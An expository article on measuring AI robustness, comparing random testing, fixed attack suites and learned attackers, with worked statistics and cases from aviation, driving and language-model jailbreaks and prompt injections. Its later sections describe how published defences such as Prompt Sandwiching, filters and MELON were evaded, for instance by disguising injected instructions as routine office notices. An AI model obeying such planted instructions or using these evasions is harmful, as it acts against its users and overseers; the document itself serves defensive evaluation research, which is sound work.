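# Learned attackers, random tests and fixed attack suites as measures of AI robustness

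## What a robustness test measures, and three ways to run one

A robustness test is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, done to learn how easily someone else could. Researchers have long run such tests on image classifiers, and they now run many on language models that read documents and act on a user's behalf. The result is usually a single figure, the percentage of attacks that worked. Its meaning depends heavily on how the testers chose the attacks.

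Suppose a language model works as an email assistant. It can access a user's inbox, calendar and files through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like read or send a message. A stranger sends the user an email with a buried instruction to forward a security code to an outside address. When the user later asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant opens the stranger's email and may then carry out the instruction. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentDojo* (2024), a language model works directly on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

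In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads, to make the model act against its user's wishes. A jailbreak is an input the user gives a model that gets it to do something its developer forbids.

The assistant's developer adds a defence, meaning anything intended to stop an attack. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against prompt injection into four families: extra instructions in the prompt, further training of the model, filters that screen what the tools return, and designs that restrict what the system around the model can do. Suppose the developer chooses a prompting defence that is easy to add, in which the system repeats the user's request after every tool result. When a customer asks how strong the defence is, the developer runs a few hundred known injections, sees 1% of them succeed, and reports that the defence blocks 99%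 of attacks. That figure is true of the injections the developer ran, but the stranger may use different ones.

### What counts as an attack, and as a success

A claim that a defence is strong needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, can see, can change and can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. For the email assistant, the threat model might be that the attacker wants the security code and can send the user email, but cannot edit the developer's instructions or the user's request. A tester who rewrites the developer's instructions may learn something useful, but hasn't broken the defence, because it wasn't claimed to stop attackers who can do that.

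Robustness tests differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the input affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, further divide black-box access by whether the attacker also sees the model's numerical scores or only the final text. Separately from the level of access, Carlini and colleagues hold that testers should assume the attacker knows that a defence exists and how it works, even in the black-box case. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system may depend on a secret key, which its owner can replace after a leak, but not on a secret design.

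A judge, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the attack succeeded. For the email assistant, a few lines of code can check whether the message with the security code was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code partly because an injection that can hijack the assistant might also hijack a language model acting as judge.

Jailbreaks rarely allow such a clean check, because someone or something has to judge whether a text is harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained classifier for most of its cases, and classifiers can make many mistakes. For *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people checked 500 model replies without knowing the automated verdicts. Of the replies that one automated judge, Granite, had flagged as successful jailbreaks of a small Qwen model, they found 14% to be harmful. For HarmBench's judge, the figure was 79%.

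With a judge in place, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its goal. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, with $N$ test inputs $x_i$, a target model $f$, a forbidden behaviour $y$, and a judge $c$ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y).$$

The formula is easier to get wrong than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length of reply they let the model write could move the ASR by up to 30% under the string-matching judges used in earlier work. Garbled replies are neither a success for the attacker nor evidence of resistance, and *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out of its main figure.

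Real attackers also get more than one try. ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so ASR@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate. Debenedetti and colleagues use a similar measure, which counts a case as broken if any attack in a given collection breaks it. How much the extra attempts add depends on how many of the same cases they break. If two attacks each work in 10% of cases, together they break between 10%, if they work on the same cases, and 20%, if they work on entirely different ones.

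### The average and the worst case

Write $A$ for the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, $p$ for one attack in that set, and $s(p)$ for the probability that $p$ succeeds against the defence. It is a probability because a language model can answer the same text differently on different runs. Testers pick their attacks according to some distribution $q$, and with enough trials their measured success rate approaches the average

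$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}[s(p)].$$

A claim of security is about a different quantity, the success of the best attack available:

$$\max_{p\in A} s(p).$$

Suppose the developer's list has 1,000 injections, of which ten work every time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 1%, but the maximum is 100%, and an attacker who knows which ten to use can get the code whenever they like. The average is the right measure when nobody is choosing the inputs, for instance to learn how often the assistant garbles ordinary mail, but not when an attacker is choosing them.

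Recent models show the same gap. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published jailbreak methods against ten models with a common judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a mean ASR of about 9%. Half of the methods never worked on it, but one worked 82% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the mean was 29.5%, and individual methods ranged from 0% to 94%.

Since an average cannot exceed a maximum,

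$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}[s(p)] \;\le\; \max_{p\in A} s(p)$$

for every $q$ that stays within the threat model. So any successful attack gives a lower bound on how vulnerable the defence is, give or take sampling error and provided the judge was right. This holds however the tester came by the attack. But nothing in the inequality limits the right-hand side from above. Taking the best result in place of the average doesn't change this: *JailBound* (2026) writes the worst case as the most effective attack in a set of $K$ candidates, and the maximum over a set that somebody has assembled is still only a lower bound on the maximum over $A$.

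Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) named the gap in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They worked with image classifiers, where the attacker may alter each picture slightly, and defined the true adversarial risk $L$ as the loss under the worst permitted alteration, averaged over pictures. A paper reports $\hat{L}(f)$, the loss under the alterations that one particular attacker $f$ finds. They call the difference $L - \hat{L}(f)$ the model's obscurity to that attacker. In ordinary machine learning, the score on held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of the quantity people care about, but $\hat{L}(f)$ is biased and always makes the model look more robust than it is. A low $\hat{L}(f)$ can mean that few working attacks exist, or that many exist and $f$ is bad at finding them, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

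A bigger test could not settle the question for a space as large as all possible emails. *Escaping Alignment* describes about 10,000 attempts per harmful request on models of moderate size, and some requests still got no harmful answer. The analysis treats those as censored observations, the way a medical study treats a patient who is still alive when the study ends. The attempts give a lower bound on the height of the barrier, but how much higher it is remains unknown.

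An upper bound has to come from a proof, and a proof requires limits on the attacker. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a bound for attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input. It states that the bound does not extend to prompt injections and jailbreaks, which can differ from the original text by any amount. For those attacks, the paper offers a regression fitted to past data, which may forecast well but does not guarantee an upper bound.

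### Random, fixed and learned

In these terms, the ways to test a defence differ in where $q$ comes from.

Random testing draws inputs from a distribution that does not change with the results. For example, the developer might generate injections by filling templates with random wording. Carlini and colleagues illustrate how this method can miss rare failures with a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

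A fixed attack suite is a set list of attacks or attack templates, run unchanged against every defence. Such suites need few resources to run and let laboratories compare results, but they become outdated. For example, Li and colleagues built new and harder tasks for their 2026 benchmark, but their default attack is a generic one taken from AgentDojo, published two years earlier.

A learned attacker is a model whose weights are trained by reinforcement learning to produce successful attacks. It writes an attack, the judge scores the outcome, and training uses the score as a reward to make similar text more likely when the score is high. This moves $q$ during the test towards the region where $s(p)$ is high for the defence being tested. The final result is still an average over some $q$, and therefore still a lower bound, but the hope is that it lies much closer to the maximum.

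Here, a test is "targeted" when its inputs concentrate on the failures of the particular defence being tested. The word has other meanings in the literature. For image classifiers, a targeted attack forces a specific wrong label, such as "ostrich", rather than just any wrong label. In AgentDojo, the "targeted attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the attack achieves the attacker's goal, rather than only disrupting the user's task. A generic injection copied from a list can score well on that measure without being targeted in the sense used here.

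### Adaptive attacks, from image classifiers onwards

The case for targeted tests comes largely from image classifiers, where the standard attack computes which tiny change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error (the gradient), makes that change, and repeats. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, which stopped the standard attack, but tiny changes to the pixels could still cause misclassification. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. By 2020, nearly every new defence was evaluated against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks changed in response to the defence under test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive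 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen such defences they examined. Often the original evaluation had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. The same year, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, packaged four attacks with fixed settings as AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure in nearly every case, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

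AutoAttack's settings are fixed, but each of its four attacks runs a new search, for every model and picture, for a change that makes the model misclassify the picture. This makes it much stronger than a list of old attack strings. Croce and Hein still offered it as a minimum test. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result beside the best known accuracy for each model, in case someone has since found a better attack. It covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

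Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. This seems to conflict with the idea of a learned attacker. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish two parts of an adaptive attack. People who understand a defence invent new "knobs" for the attack, such as rotating a picture between queries to keep a detector from flagging the repetition, and then the knobs have to be set well. The researchers used reinforcement learning to set them, with black-box access to image classifiers, and beat the best existing black-box adaptive attack. They left the inventing to people because they considered it still intractable to automate.

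The distinction is less clear with language models, because an attacker that writes free text can happen on a tactic nobody listed for it. But people are still involved. When Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each one.

The paper used attacks based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human ingenuity. All four adapt, but they store what they learn in different places. The search procedure keeps a pool of candidate prompts and has a language model suggest variations on the better ones. A human attacker has memory and notes. Reinforcement learning stores its discoveries in the attacker's weights, so it produces not only a few working strings but also a model that can write new attacks for cases it has never seen. Experiments are needed to determine how good those new attacks are. "Learned"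 is therefore a narrower term than "adaptive", because every attacker trained against the defence under test is adaptive, while many adaptive attacks involve no training.

### Benchmarks

Most of the experiments on language models draw their test cases from a handful of public collections.

- AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack team, with 97 user tasks and 629 prompt-injection cases at its release. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of combinations at over 900.
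- InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, has 1,054 prompt-injection cases, which pair 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. It hands the model the poisoned tool result directly, so it doesn't test planning over many steps.
- AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 prompt-injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its tasks require the assistant to follow some harmless instructions found in outside material, so a defence that ignores all such instructions fails the tasks.
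- HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, covers jailbreaks, with 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse. Its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

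## Why random testing misses rare failures

Suppose the developer of the email assistant generates injections at random from templates, and write $r$ for the probability that one of them succeeds. If the tests are independent, the first success takes $1/r$ tests on average, so at $r = 0.001$ the developer should expect to run about a thousand. The wait varies a lot, though. The chance that $n$ tests in a row find nothing is

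$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn},$$

which comes to 37% for a thousand tests at this rate. More than a third of developers who ran a thousand tests on this defence would report no failures at all.

The same formula shows how little a run without failures proves. The chance of passing all $n$ tests is $(1-r)^n$, which falls below 5% when $r$ is above roughly $3/n$, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a thousand tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that $r$ is below 0.3%, but can't rule out lower failure rates with the same confidence.

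The odds are much better for the attacker. At $r = 0.001$, an attacker who sends ten thousand random injections will fail every time in only about one in 22,000 campaigns. To hold an attacker with $m$ attempts to a 5% chance of success, the developer needs $r$ below about $0.05/m$. By the rule of three, showing that takes about $60m$ clean tests, or about 600,000 for ten thousand attempts. These figures assume an attacker who draws from the developer's own distribution and learns nothing from failed attempts.

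Physical systems have the same problem at a larger scale. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without a crash. They also measured the problem on a simulated humanoid robot trained to stay standing. The median robot fell about once in 110,000 simulation runs. A tester would need more than 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than it took to train the robot.

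### Guiding the search

To run only the dangerous inputs, a tester would need a way to identify them in advance. A program could learn to do this from examples of failures, but there are hardly any. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problem of automated driving to this rarity, combined with the huge number of situations that traffic can produce.

Uesato and colleagues collected failures from versions of the agent from earlier in its training. These weaker versions fail more often than the final agent, often in similar situations. The researchers trained a neural network on these failures to predict, from an episode's starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. Running this predictor takes very little computation compared with running the simulation. The search draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with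 the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

In a driving simulator, random testing needed a median of about 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while testing guided by a trained predictor needed 5. For the humanoid, the median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. When the methods were compared agent by agent, the median reductions were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reductions in hours, including the time to train the predictor, were smaller, at 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid, where random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall.

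The method depends on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. A cruder version only replays the starting conditions that caused failures in training. It never found a fall for one of the humanoid agents, because the agent had learned to handle those starting positions but still fell from others.

Adaptive stress testing, a method developed for aircraft, needs no weaker agents. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. In their simulator, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose how the pilots flew whenever they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. It was looking for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With $s$ for the state of the simulation,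 $x$ for the disturbance chosen at that step and $d$ for the closest distance between the aircraft, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near-collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every step before the end,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a constant of zero or more. The second line gives the search something to learn from before it has found any failure, since a near miss scores better than a wide one. The third line rewards ordinary flying. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among all the paths that end in a near-collision, the search prefers the likeliest.

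The algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far and returns more often to the branches that scored well. It adapts to earlier results but trains no weights, so it is not a learned attacker. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues note that for the remaining encounters, nobody can tell whether no near-collision was reachable or the search missed it. In a separate comparison that gave both methods the same computing time, the tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while plain random simulation found none at any time limit tried.

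Some of these failures were useful to know about. In one, three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and were all told to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without separating in height. The ACAS X team already knew of this flaw and was working on it. Other near-collisions required one aircraft to swerve violently towards another just as they were about to pass, which pilots almost never do.

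*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the method's tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which does train a neural network, and used less computation to find failures that were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied the method to the software that predicts an airliner's path.

### How often does it fail in ordinary use?

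The figure of 18 in 100 does not estimate collision risk, because the encounters began from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered the pilots towards it. To estimate the actual risk, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran ordinary random simulations of about six million encounters. Lee and colleagues report that near-collisions occurred at a rate of 1.7 per 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 per 10,000 with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. Random testing is slow, but its failure count gives an estimate of how often the system fails, which the count from a guided search does not.

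A guided search can recover the rate if the tester keeps track of how heavily the search favoured each input. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ turns up in ordinary use, $q(x)$ the probability that the tester picks it, and $f(x)$ the probability that the system fails on it. The failure rate in ordinary use is

$$r = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The second form only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, but it turns the sum into an average over the tester's own inputs, with each failure weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$. So the tester draws $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$, records $c_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, and computes

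$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Suppose one in a thousand of the messages that the email assistant reads quotes somebody else's instructions, and that the assistant mishandles half of those and no others. The true failure rate is 0.05%. A test of a thousand ordinary messages would produce half a failure on average, and 61% of the time it would produce none. If the developer instead uses importance sampling and makes half of the thousand test messages contain quoted instructions, about 250 tests fail. Such messages are 500 times as common in the test as in real mail, so each failure gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimated failure rate is $250 \times 0.002 / 1000 = 0.0005$, or 0.05%, with a standard error of about a twentieth of the estimate. Getting the same precision from ordinary mail would take about 670,000 messages.

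The correction breaks down when $q$ gives too little or no probability to some of the failures. If the assistant also always mishandles another kind of message, which makes up one in 10,000 and which the developer hasn't thought of, the true failure rate is 0.06%. But if the test never includes such a message, the estimate stays at 0.05% however long the test runs. Including it very rarely is hardly better. If one test message in 100,000 is of this kind, a thousand tests will miss it 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, a single failure with a weight of 10 pushes the estimate to about 1%. The estimator is still right on average over many repetitions, but the developer runs it once and almost certainly gets a number that is too low, without being able to tell from the data.

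Estimating a failure rate is much harder to speed up than finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to cover every kind. Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor for both tasks. They show that the most precise estimate comes from picking inputs in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, which favours dangerous conditions while still sampling mildly dangerous ones. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions for finding one failure. In case the predictor is bad, they suggest running random testing alongside and trusting its result if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

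The largest saving of this kind comes from automated driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to drive normally except for an occasional hostile manoeuvre. Standard deep reinforcement learning failed even at the simpler task of making the test vehicle crash as often as possible. Training stalled at the start because almost all of the data came from moments when no crash was likely. Training worked after the researchers discarded the uncritical moments, which were 99.3% of all time steps.

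On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused crashes in about 3 of every 1,000 tests, compared with 1.6 in 10 million for normal traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave matching estimates of the crash rate. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with normal traffic (enough to see about thirty crashes) and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic. The same traffic, without retraining, also sped up testing of a second vehicle model by a factor of about a thousand.

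A failed design by Feng and colleagues shows how easily a test can lose coverage. The hostile traffic learned from data collected with its own current policy. Crashes became more frequent as training went on, but the weighted estimate came out below the true crash rate. They solved this by collecting the data with a separate policy that did not change. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to testing environments that adapt.

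All of this requires a known $p(x)$. Aviation researchers fitted their distribution to radar records, and Feng and colleagues used large collections of real driving data. The email developer could do something similar for ordinary mail, but prompt injections have no natural frequency to estimate, since an attacker chooses them.

### A lead over random testing that disappeared

Guided search can also fail to beat random testing. In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, their reinforcement-learning tester for self-driving software, found more violations than random generation. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the original code in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. In the simulator, the tester controls the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather, and tries to make the self-driving system collide, leave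 its lane or break another requirement.

Giamattei and colleagues found a setting in the code, at first undocumented, that decided how the simulator recognised a violation. By default, a violation counted for the random tester only if the computed distance between two objects fell to zero. Most collisions were missed because the distance came close to zero without reaching it. For MORLOT, a collision counted whenever the simulator's sensors registered it. Giamattei and colleagues then used the sensors for the random tester too and ran each method for 20 four-hour sessions on every route. The average numbers of violations per session were as follows.

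| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Without the sensors, the original result holds up. With them, MORLOT and random generation are statistically indistinguishable.

This was because MORLOT was hardly learning. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. But each situation was described by 19 continuous measurements, so MORLOT almost never encountered the same one twice and could seldom use what it had stored. It also wasted much of its time on a requirement that was nearly impossible to violate but still gave a high reward for getting close.

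Giamattei and colleagues then improved the tester by replacing the table with a neural network and giving it only one goal, to cause a collision with the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random generation on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. The tester was also rewarded for bringing the two cars close together, and it learned to do this by steering the car in front back towards the self-driving car, which rarely caused a crash on the left turn. Random actions mostly cancelled out, so the car in front went straight ahead into an obstacle at the start of the bend, which was an effective way to cause a crash.

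So a reward that doesn't quite match the failure can make a trained tester worse than a random one. The failures here were also more common than in the earlier examples. On the left-turn route, the random tester found a violation about every sixteen minutes, so a guided search could save much less time than in the humanoid case.

### Ten thousand random tries at a language model

Random testing also works on language models that fail often enough. Best-of-N jailbreaking uses it as an attack. A program randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a forbidden request, sends it, and tries again with new changes until the model complies or $N$ attempts run out. No attempt uses the results of earlier ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, with people checking the replies that an automated judge had flagged. With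 up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. Sending Claude the unchanged request once worked 0.6% of the time. On GPT-4o, a hundred attempts per request succeeded on half of the requests, at a cost of $9.

This is strong evidence against dismissing random tests, which showed that these models were vulnerable without using a learned attacker. They succeeded because the failures were common enough to appear within ten thousand draws. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured single-attempt rates for three small open-weight models with no added defence. Random variations succeeded on 11%, 17% and 4% of individual attempts, and on 89%, 92% and 62% of requests within a hundred attempts.

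Those last figures are lower than the simple formula predicts. If every attempt had the same 4% chance, a hundred attempts would break almost 99% of requests, not 62%. The requests differ, and some are much harder than the average. With $r_j$ for the single-attempt rate on request $j$ and $J$ requests in all,

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-r_j)^N.$$

Repeated attempts break the easy requests first and leave the harder ones, so the share of requests broken rises more and more slowly. For example, if success rates per attempt were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts would be $1/(N+1)$. This shrinks far more slowly than the exponential decline that would occur if every request had the same rate.

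Hughes and colleagues fitted their curves with a power law, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$. Using only the first 1,000 attempts on text, they predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they underestimated it for the most vulnerable models. A developer could use such a fit to estimate how often an attacker would succeed with more attempts than the developer tested.

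Later papers disagree about how far the curve can be trusted. *Babel* (2026) generated 7,200 variations per request and found that a related formula fits. It attributes the growth to variation in how heavily the request is disguised, which roughly follows a bell curve. Halder and colleagues (2026) reported that growth switches to a faster, exponential form at large $N$. *Escaping Alignment* finds no clean power law at all, and suggests that the switch comes from the limited size of the datasets. The formula above makes this plausible, because any finite list has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on the others, only that request's exponential is left. Forecasts reaching ten times further than the data have worked reasonably well, but I would not rely on a curve fitted to 159 requests to predict the results of a million attempts.

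The attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that one arm of their experiment had sent the same text a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off, so the hundred attempts amounted to one. They now recommend checking what share of the replies are distinct. Hughes and colleagues found that trying 500 random variations of each request got harmful replies to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as sending the plain request 500 times, even with the model's randomness on. When they resent a prompt that had succeeded once, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time.

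A low failure rate on single attempts can be a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker. On one model, Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE, a defence that has the model assess each request before answering, with a separate classifier that screens requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier 95.6%, so by this measure SAGE was about twenty times better. After a hundred attempts per request, at least one attempt had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. SAGE's misses were spread more widely than the classifier's, which were concentrated on a few requests.

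Feedback still saves attempts when good attacks are scarce. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) attacked 15 models using only the ten weakest jailbreaks from a collection of known ones. Choosing at random succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% for an algorithm that favours whatever has worked so far.

More attempts also don't help a tester who samples from the wrong distribution. Against SAGE, a hundred random changes of spelling and capitalisation per request broke 3% of requests on one of the three small models and none on the other two. When Zhang and colleagues used the same hundred attempts on a version of the request rewritten in a different form, they broke 67%, 22% and 15%. The figures were 24%, 8% and 1% when counting only replies with operationally useful detail. By the rule of three, a hundred clean tests on a single request put an upper bound of about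 3% on the success rate of random misspellings, but no bound on that of the rewritten request.

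## Why fixed attack suites overstate a defence's strength

Every attack in a typical fixed suite has broken some system before, so testers can find strong attacks without relying on luck or knowing where to look for failures. But developers can read the same suite and design a defence to block those attacks, so a good score can overstate how well the defence resists others.

Suppose researchers publish prompt injections that hijacked then-current models. The developer of an email assistant collects them, builds a defence using some of them as examples, and tests it on the whole list. At first 20% get through. The developer studies those, adjusts the defence to stop them and runs the list again. After a few rounds only 1% get through. But the developer has used the score to choose between versions of the defence, so it is no longer an independent check on the chosen version.

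Write $L$ for the list and $s_d(p)$ for the probability that attack $p$ succeeds against defence $d$. The developer has been looking for the $d$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{p\in L} s_d(p),$$

and attacks outside $L$ don't appear in this sum at all. At the extreme, a filter could store the exact text of every attack on the list and block only those. It would score a perfect 0%, and an attacker could get past it by changing one word. Real defences generalise further than that. How much further depends on what they learn from the examples.

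### What defences learn from known attacks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, examined StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model on examples of injections. In these examples, the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt and uses stock phrases. To find out whether the models had learned these surface features, the researchers tested them on harmless prompts. One test put two exam questions in the same prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ training refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the training, it refused 0.5% and 4%. In another test, inserting a single word that is common in attacks, such as "override", raised refusals by up to 50%, while inserting random technical terms of similar length did not.

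Refusing harmless questions annoys users but doesn't directly help an attacker. However, if a model recognises injections by their position and vocabulary, an attacker has an obvious reason to change both.

Filters show a similar weakness. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. Fomin measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held back one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. This means the share of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that the classifier put in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

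Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could do well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. The gap also appeared on other datasets, and four standard remedies failed to close it. The classifiers got worse merely because the test attacks came from a different collection, even though nobody was trying to fool them.

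### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues studied how twelve defences, in four classes, hold up when attackers adapt to them. Their paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, in 2026.

- Three work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for instance with special delimiters, so that the model can tell it apart from real instructions. Prompt Sandwiching, the email developer's choice, repeats the user's request. RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks.
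- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON concludes that the call came from an injection.

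The researchers attacked these defences in four ways. The gradient attack, which they used only on RPO, was an existing algorithm that swaps words according to the model's gradients. In the search attack, a language model rated each new attempt from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per test case. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions per test case. In each session it got five consecutive tries, and it received the target's reply and a score after each one. It also had access to the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. Finally, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

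The next table gives the results of the automated attacks. The fixed attack is the one built into AgentDojo, and a dash marks defences that the researchers tested on other benchmarks. The figures for the four filters use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and those for MELON use Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Type of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% | search |
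| Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% | search |
| RPO | – | 98% | reinforcement learning |
| RPO | – | 96% | gradient |
| Circuit Breakers | – | 100% | reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | – | every case tested | reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | search |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | search |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | search |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | search |
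| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | search |
| Data Sentinel | – | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | reinforcement learning |
| MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence | search |

The successful attacks often exploited how the defence worked. Prompt Sandwiching draws the model's attention back to the user's task, so one attack presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before it could do that task. The filters look for obviously hostile text, and many of the attacks that got past them read like routine office notices. Against MELON, the search found instructions that applied only when the assistant was not summarising, so the second run never made the suspicious call. The search succeeded 76% of the time even when it was given no information about MELON, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run.

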